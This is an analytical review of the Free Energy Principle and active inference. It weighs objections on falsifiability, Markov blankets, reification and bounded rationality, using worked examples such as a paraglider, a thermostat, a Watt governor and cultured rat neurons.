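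The information bonus is harder to defend for sophisticated inference. A sophisticated agent already foresees how it will use what it learns, so the bonus counts the benefit of that information a second time. Wei warns that the bonus may distract the agent from its task unless the weight on reward is high. At least for an agent whose only aim is reward, the best β is then one that makes the information term irrelevant.

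### The subsumption thesis and the paraglider

Da Costa, Tenka and colleagues claim that active inference "englobes the principles of expected utility theory", because removing the information term leaves the average of log C, which acts as a utility. They add that one can rewrite any reinforcement-learning algorithm as active inference if the algorithm meets the theory's assumptions. In *Addressing the Subsumption Thesis*, Noé Kuhn tests the claim that expected utility theory is a special case of active inference.

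Some of the evidence for active inference comes from comparisons with weak baselines. In one version of the T-maze, an agent that enters an arm can't leave, and advocates of active inference had reported that an expected-utility agent is indifferent to seeing the cue first. Kuhn points out that it should prefer to see the cue. Guessing gives 1 or −1 with equal probability, for an average of 0, whereas checking the cue and then collecting the reward gives 1. In another version, the agent can correct a wrong guess, so guessing earns 2 or 0 over two steps and checking earns a sure 1. The averages are equal, but any agent with diminishing marginal utility checks the cue. For instance, if utility is the square root of total reward, guessing has an expected utility of 0.71, compared with 1 for checking.

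Kuhn's own example is a paraglider choosing between two paths.

| Path | Where it leads | Average height | Entropy | G, without the constant, at β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safer | 1 km summit (60%), chasm (40%) | 0.6 | 0.673 | −1.273 |
| Riskier | 1.5 km summit (40%), chasm (60%) | 0.6 | 0.673 | −1.273 |

The reward is the height in kilometres, with 0 for the chasm. The paraglider can see where she is, so there is no ambiguity, and G is minus the sum of the average reward and the entropy of the outcome. The active inference agent is indifferent between the paths. An expected-utility agent is indifferent only if its utility is proportional to height. If utility is the square root of height, the safer path has an expected utility of 0.6 and the riskier one 0.49. If utility is height squared, the values are 0.6 and 0.9.

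The active inference agent would also prefer the safer path if C used the square root of height, so the example shows less than it seems to. Kuhn recognises this, but doubts that personal utility functions fit the physical outlook of active inference. If they don't fit, the theory can't represent ordinary differences in attitudes to risk. Including them would mean adopting the economist's utility function.

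Suppose we add a cable car to the example that always reaches the 1 km summit. An expected-utility agent that prefers the summit to the chasm takes the cable car rather than the safer path, whatever the shape of its utility function. The active inference agent with β = 1 chooses the safer path, even though it has a 40 per cent chance of ending in the chasm, because its G of −1.273 is better than the cable car's −1. The agent prefers the cable car only when β exceeds 1.68. Da Costa, Tenka and colleagues describe minimising risk as leading to risk-averse decisions, which is true when the bad outcome is very improbable under C. Here the chasm has a probability of 0.12 under C, and the agent tries to match it.

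Kuhn then links the economist's approach to active inference by applying the free-energy objective to a distribution Q over outcomes, with a prior over outcomes as the default. If the resulting Gibbs distribution serves as C, the bounded agent minimises the divergence of Q from C. This divergence equals G in fully observed problems and G minus the ambiguity in partly observed ones. The latter quantity is again the free energy of the expected future, so Kuhn's bounded agent would also be indifferent between the live and random screens.

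The bridge assumes that C is the same for every action. This assumption fails if the prior describes what each action would actually lead to, since the paraglider's safer path never reaches the higher summit and the riskier path never reaches the lower one. It holds if the same prior over outcomes, such as a uniform prior, applies to every action. The agent then incurs a penalty for making its outcomes predictable, which explains why it dislikes the cable car.

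When the world model is fixed, the free-energy objective applies the penalty to the policy instead. If the default is uniform over the cable car and the two paths, and utility equals height, the agent takes the cable car 43 per cent of the time at β = 1 and each path 29 per cent. The cable car is its most probable choice at every positive β. Kuhn's equivalence therefore relates active inference to one kind of bounded rationality, in which the default describes outcomes rather than actions.

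### Keeping utility and belief apart

The dark-room objection does not apply to an objective with a separate utility function. An agent that dislikes the room has a reason to leave, however well it can predict the darkness, though it may still stay if its default is to stay and β is low. This kind of objective can also describe the worried drinker, because his world model can assign a high probability to a drunken evening while his utility function assigns it a low value. His case becomes a problem only if the modeller also lets the agent choose its world model, which is the step that makes agents optimistic about lotteries.

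Sun and Firestone's complaint about convenient predictions also applies to convenient utilities, which gives the modeller another reason to fix utilities in advance. But using utilities doesn't require her to claim that desires are really something else.

The objective contains no information bonus, so the disputes over the right form of expected free energy don't arise, and neither does Wei's worry about distraction. The woman turns on the live screen if it will improve a later decision, and how much she values it depends on the stakes. If the modeller adds an information bonus, the disputes and the worry both return. The odd preference for the chasm also returns if the modeller measures the KL divergence over outcomes and uses a uniform default in place of what the world would do.

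## Objections to the principle as an explanation

A biologist could accept every step of the derivation, including the steps with mathematical gaps, and still ask what the principle explains about a cell or a brain. The most common objection is that no observation could count against it.

### A principle that no experiment can refute

Friston accepts this but doesn't consider it a fault, because he thinks experiments test only the models built with the principle. He and his co-authors wrote in 2012 that "the tautology here is deliberate", and compared it with natural selection, where creatures exist because they are fit and count as fit because they exist. Colombo and Wright (2018), in *First principles in the life sciences*, quote this passage alongside other advocates' descriptions of the principle as an imperative, a law of nature and a simple postulate.

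The comparison with natural selection helps less than it seems to, because biologists avoid the circularity by predicting survival from a separate trait, such as a finch's beak depth during a drought. An advocate of the principle would likewise have to say in advance which states are improbable for an organism. Colombo and Wright repeat a question from the neuroscientists Samuel Gershman and Nathaniel Daw about whether the first amphibian to leave the water should have dived back in. Until someone specifies the animal's model, the principle fits either outcome, because an advocate can say that the animal dived back to avoid a surprising place or stayed on land because it expected to explore.

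Critics reply that if no result can refute a principle, no result can confirm it either. Suppose one model of a neural circuit makes the recorded data ten times as probable as another model does. The data then favour the first model by ten to one, but they don't support the principle if both models are consistent with it. Showing that a system fails the conditions in the derivation doesn't refute the principle either. When Pearson found that the flow across the edge of a chemical spot was not a Markov blanket, the result showed only that the principle doesn't cover spots described in that way.

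Gershman (2019), in *What does the free energy principle tell us about the brain?*, calls the principle "unobjectionable" as mathematics but finds no fixed set of distinctive claims in it about the brain. If the brain can hold any belief, minimising variational free energy during perception is the same as following Bayes' rule, so the theory predicts nothing that the older "Bayesian brain" hypothesis doesn't. Distinctive predictions come from restricting the beliefs. For example, someone who treats a stranger's height and weight as independent to simplify the problem will make systematic errors that exact inference avoids.

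Predictive coding, the theory that higher brain areas send predictions down and receive errors back, also needs assumptions beyond the principle itself. Gershman lists a hierarchical model of the world, Gaussian beliefs in which hidden causes are independent, a particular approximation to the free energy, and gradient descent. If an experiment failed to find the expected error signals, a researcher could drop any one of these assumptions and keep the principle. Gershman worries that unless the assumptions are separated, nobody can tell which of them is responsible for a success or a failure.

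Falsifiability may be the wrong standard for a principle, though. *Thoughts on the Falsifiability of the Free Energy Principle* (2020) describes an imaginary "Principle of Prime Action", under which a particle's action (a number physicists calculate from its path) is always prime. No trajectory could refute this, because somebody could always invent a formula for the action that gives a prime. The real principle of least action is far better because the formulas it needs are generally simple. By this standard, the Free Energy Principle is justified only if it makes good models simpler or easier to find.

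### Byrnes and Leventov on whether it helps

Byrnes, in *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle*, argues that it does neither. He objects to the principle as a theory of the whole brain, but not to the hypothesis that the cortex performs approximate Bayesian inference, which could turn out to be false. He compares the principle with Noether's theorem, which derives a conservation law from each symmetry in the laws of physics. The theorem is also a tautology, but physicists who try to avoid it end up proving it again whenever they show that a spinning molecule keeps its angular momentum. By contrast, Byrnes knows of no claim about the brain's algorithms that mentioning free energy makes clearer.

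Byrnes's main example is a thermostat, in which a metal coil moves with the temperature and switches on a heater. In the language of active inference, the thermostat "predicts" a constant temperature and makes the prediction come true. Byrnes asks what happens if two thermostats control one heater. Suppose one is set to 18 degrees and the other to 20. If the heater runs only when both switches are on, the room stays near 18, and if either is enough, it stays near 20. This is easy to see by thinking about the switches, whereas someone who thinks in terms of predictions has to work out what the pair jointly "expects", and will probably need to think about the switches to do so.

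Roman Leventov replied to Byrnes in *A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle*, posted on the forum LessWrong in March 2023. He values the principle as a general vocabulary for agents, including ones whose design nobody knows in advance. He argues that control theory suits machines that engineers have designed but is a very incomplete guide to brains and trained neural networks. Byrnes had also used reinforcement learning to describe a lizard that seeks warmth when cold. Leventov replies that this description is no more natural than one based on active inference, and that scientists should find out which algorithm better predicts the lizard's behavior.

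That is a fair answer about the lizard, but Leventov also prefers active inference because it is more general and includes reinforcement learning as a limiting case. When two theories compete to explain the same behaviour, the more general one is at a disadvantage, because a theory that could have accommodated many other behaviours gains less support from accommodating this one.

Leventov's best evidence of usefulness is DishBrain, a 2022 experiment in which Brett Kagan and colleagues connected cultured neurons to a simulated game of Pong. The cells received regular stimulation after hitting the ball and random stimulation after missing it, and appeared to learn within five minutes. Active inference suggested this form of feedback, which is evidence that it can be a useful source of ideas. A simpler possible explanation for the result is that random stimulation disturbed whatever connections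 produced the miss, while regular stimulation left the successful ones alone. Leventov also treats active inference as "merely inspired by the FEP", so its success with DishBrain would not confirm the principle.

Byrnes has the stronger argument about thermostats, and he offers a useful check on bolder claims. If someone says the principle implies that organisms do X, we can look for a very simple system that keeps itself stable without doing X. For example, a thermostat with a fixed setting can keep a room's temperature steady for years without learning anything, so stability does not imply learning.

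### Mistaking the model for the world

In *The math is not the territory*, Andrews (2021) argues that both critics and advocates are wrong to ask whether the principle is true. Andrews distinguishes a model's structure, its equations, from its construal, what a scientist takes those equations to represent. In 1910 the chemist Alfred Lotka published equations for chemical reactions that are sped up by their own products. In 1926 Vito Volterra used equivalent equations to explain why predatory fish had multiplied in the Adriatic when the First World War nearly stopped fishing. On their own, the equations are not true of either chemicals or fish. If the Free Energy Principle is likewise only a structure, demanding that it be falsifiable is a category error.

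Andrews also warns against reification, which means treating a feature of the model as a feature of the world. An example is mistaking variational free energy for a physical energy.

Under this defence, the principle is a set of equations without an interpretation, so it can't support claims about how organisms must behave, such as Friston's 2013 statement that "systems that do not minimize free energy cannot exist".

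In *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues (2022) find the same confusion in the use of Markov blankets. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced these in 1988 for reasoning about networks of causes. A variable's blanket consists of its direct causes, its direct effects, and any other direct causes of those effects. In an example adapted from Pearl, a cat or a burglar causes movement in a house, and movement or a power surge sets off an alarm. Two neighbours, Gloria and John, phone the owner if they hear the alarm, but John has tinnitus and sometimes phones when it is silent.

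The alarm's Markov blanket consists of the movement, the surge, the two phone calls and John's tinnitus. Once those five are known, nothing else in the network helps to predict whether the alarm rang. But John's ears are not part of the alarm's physical boundary, and if the owner left the tinnitus out of her model, the blanket would change without any change to the house.

Bruineberg and colleagues call blankets of this kind "Pearl blankets" and reserve "Friston blankets" for supposed real boundaries, such as the one between an organism and its surroundings. A scientist who uses a Pearl blanket performs inference with a model. The claim that the organism itself performs inference within a model, behind its own boundary, requires further philosophical premises that the mathematics does not supply. Philosophers who use blankets to argue about where the mind ends need those premises.

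Ramstead (2021), in *The empire strikes back*, replies that both kinds of blanket are simply Markov blankets in different mathematical settings, much as the number 1 has a next number among the whole numbers but not among the real numbers. He adds that an instrumentalist reading is "available and informative". On that reading, all scientific models are literally false but useful fictions, so a scientist can draw a boundary as part of a model and compare it with other boundaries by how well the models fit.

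Ramstead is right about the mathematics, but Bruineberg and colleagues objected to what people infer from it. His instrumentalism also weakens the claims that made the principle famous.

| Stronger claim | What an instrumentalist can say |
|---|---|
| Nothing can exist unless it minimises free energy | Anything that meets the conditions can be modelled as if it minimised free energy |
| An organism or a mind ends at its Markov blanket | A model with this boundary fits the data better than its rivals |
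| The brain infers the causes of its sensations | Treating the brain as if it did so helps to predict its activity |

The entries on the right are reasonable, and the second and third can be tested for a particular model. None of them determines where a mind ends, because a different boundary may suit a different purpose.

Several advocates have accepted the weaker reading. In *The Physics of ‘As If’*, Friston points out that the founding papers are full of phrases like "as if" and "appears to". *A framework for the use of generative modelling in non-equilibrium statistical mechanics* (2024) calls inference a "useful explanatory fiction" that the object may or may not entertain. *On the Map-Territory Fallacy Fallacy* (Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and Friston, 2022) argues that the charge of reification is mistaken because the principle is a scientist's model of systems that look as if they model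 their surroundings. This answers the charge against careful users but gives no reason to think that any particular system contains a model.

Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, place interpretations of Markov blankets on a continuum from useful fiction to real boundary. A scientist can start with a convenient description and add detail about the actual causes until a more realist claim is justified. They suggest we may say a system has a model if that hypothesis leads to predictions we would not otherwise have made. *There is no “inference within a model”*, another commentary on Bruineberg and colleagues, is less optimistic, arguing that neither kind of blanket is the right tool for deciding whether the mind extends beyond the head.

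### A steam engine that infers

A system can fit a free-energy description without inferring anything. Seth and colleagues mention James Watt's governor, which kept steam engines at a constant speed. *Representation in Dynamical Systems* (2021) explains that the engine's flywheel turns a vertical spindle with two metal balls attached. When the wheel speeds up, the balls swing outwards and a linkage closes the steam valve, which slows the wheel.

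Let v be the wheel's speed and x the height of the balls, both relative to their normal values. Ignoring inertia, suppose that after a small disturbance

dx/dt = v − 2x

The spin pushes the balls up and gravity pulls them back. Now pretend that x is the governor's best guess about the steam pressure. In the model we attribute to it, pressure has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and speed equals pressure plus noise with a variance of 1. For a Gaussian belief with mean x and fixed variance, the variational free energy is

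F = ½(v − x)² + ½x² + a constant

Gradient descent on F gives dx/dt = (v − x) − x = v − 2x, which is the governor's own equation. If the speed holds at v, the balls settle at v/2, the same estimate that Bayes' rule gives. If an engineer added a spring that doubled the downward pull to 4x, the description would fit again with a prior variance of 1/3. In the language of inference, the governor would then have a stronger prior belief that the pressure is normal.

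Somebody else could interpret the height as a belief about the load on the engine, which slows the wheel. The best guess about the load would be −x, but F and the motion would be the same as before, so the governor's behaviour cannot show which of the two the height is a belief about.

Seth and colleagues argue that an observer can treat the governor as a model of its surroundings, but that the governor does not have a model itself. An engineer who has a model of the engine can work out what would happen if a belt snapped, whereas the governor responds only once the wheel speeds up. Some advocates use "inference" in a weaker sense, in which two pendulum clocks that fall into step on a shared beam infer each other's motion. Colombo and Wright object that this changes the subject, and the claim that brains infer is much less interesting in this sense.

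Tanabe (2026), in *System-level nonequivalence between integrated information and expected free energy*, shows that expected free energy can fail to reflect how a system is wired. The paper compares two networks of three on-off units, in which each unit copies the state of one unit with 75 per cent reliability. In one network, the copying runs in a ring. In the other, two units copy each other and the third copies itself. When all three units are on, both networks have the same probability of moving to each possible next state, including a 42 per cent (0.75³) chance of staying fully on. They therefore have the same expected free energy for that step, given the same preferences. An experimenter could tell them apart by switching off one unit and seeing which unit tends to be off at the next step. The result covers a single step from a single state, and Tanabe notes that a richer model could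 represent the wiring.

Colombo and Wright describe mechanist philosophers, who hold that an explanation in biology must identify which parts do what. The principle identifies no parts. Its advocates can offer predictive coding as the mechanism, but other algorithms might also minimise free energy, and bacteria and plants have no cortical layers to run predictive coding. Even if predictive coding correctly described brains, a mechanist would regard it, rather than the principle, as the explanation. Colombo and Wright still see a use for the principle as an idealised account of what self-maintaining systems have in common. That use is reasonable if nobody mistakes such an account for a mechanism.

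### Rat neurons and two hidden signals

A 2025 review, *Dissociated neuronal cultures as model systems for self-organized prediction*, describes *Experimental validation of the free-energy principle with in vitro neural networks* (Isomura, Kotani and colleagues, 2023) as the most direct evidence yet that cultured neurons perform variational inference. The researchers grew cortical cells from rat embryos on a grid of 64 electrodes. A computer generated two hidden signals, each on at random half the time. Once a second, each of 32 electrodes either delivered a pulse or stayed silent. Sixteen followed the first signal with probability 0.75 and the second with probability 0.25, and the other sixteen did the reverse. Given a pulse from one electrode in the first group, the first signal was therefore 87.5 per cent likely to be on. The researchers repeated the same 256-second sequence in 100 sessions,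 with rests in between.

In 30 experiments under normal conditions, some neurons came to respond mainly to the first signal and others to the second. A drug that blocks a receptor involved in learning reduced this specialisation. Two other drugs, one that raises the cells' excitability and one that lowers it, also disrupted the specialisation. A simulated network failed in a similar way when the researchers changed its prior probability that a signal is on from 0.5 to 0.8 or 0.2. These results fit the idea that excitability encodes a prior, but many other accounts of learning would also predict impaired learning when neurons fire far too much or too little.

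In a stronger test, Isomura and colleagues modelled each culture as two units receiving 32 inputs, fitted the model to the first ten sessions, and predicted the other ninety. The error in the predicted connection strengths stayed below 4 per cent, and they report predicting more than 80 per cent of the neurons' responses in the last session. This goes well beyond *In vitro neural networks minimise variational free energy* (Isomura and Friston, 2018), which tested whether recorded responses were consistent with the theory.

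The 4 per cent figure for connection strengths understates the typical discrepancy, which is about 20 per cent, because it is a squared error divided by the squared size of the strengths. The researchers also inferred the strengths from the neurons' responses using the same two-unit model, rather than measuring them directly, so the comparison is partly between two outputs of one model. The forecast of responses is better evidence because it can be compared with what the electrodes recorded.

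If the forecasts had failed, the natural conclusion would have been that two units were too few or that the learning rule was wrong, not that the principle was false. Their success therefore supports the model rather than the principle. Isomura and colleagues obtained the model's cost function by integrating an equation for neural activity, and earlier work had proved that this function has the form of a variational free energy. A neuroscientist who had never heard of free energy could have used the same function, derived the same learning rule and made the same forecasts. Isomura and colleagues acknowledge that applying the principle means committing to a particular theory of the process, and that finding a free-energy description of the data is not enough to validate it.

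The model does make one substantive claim, that firing and changes in connections both reduce the same function. This could have been false, because a network could fire according to one function and learn according to another. The experiment supports the claim for cultured rat neurons. A harder test would be to compare the model's predictions with those of rival learning rules on the same ninety sessions.

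*The Emperor's New Pseudo-Theory*, a 2025 preprint, goes further than most critics. It calls the principle "fundamentally unscientific" and argues that it presents tautology as insight and ordinary feedback control as active inference. The thermostat and the governor support the second accusation for simple systems. But "unscientific" is too sweeping a verdict on everything people build with the principle, since the forecasts about rat neurons could have been wrong.

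### Which objections reach the free-energy objective

The objection that the principle can fit anything also applies to the free-energy objective because, as Gershman notes, one can always write utilities as log probabilities. With three actions, the possible policies form a triangle, and a modeller who is free to choose the utilities can produce any policy inside it.

If a modeller fixes unequal utilities and the default policy in advance, the model allows only a single curve of policies, running from the default towards the best action as β grows. Almost any observed policy would then contradict the model. If she also fixes β, the model allows only one policy.

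Gershman's worry about assigning credit and blame also applies to free-energy models of bounded rationality. When a policy lies off the curve, the utilities, the default or the KL penalty may be wrong. Researchers can address this by changing one thing at a time, as Dean and Neligh did when they raised the prize for a correct answer.

Anyone who treats β as a store of mental energy, or says that a shopper computes a KL divergence, risks reification. A modeller who makes only as-if claims avoids this risk and needs no mechanism. The dispute about Markov blankets doesn't affect her either, because she makes no claim about where the agent ends.

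An objection similar to Byrnes's complaint about bacteria and brains applies to free-energy models of bounded rationality. The same formula can describe a chess player and a company, so it can't explain why they behave differently. The explanation has to come from the utilities, defaults and values of β that the modeller finds for each.
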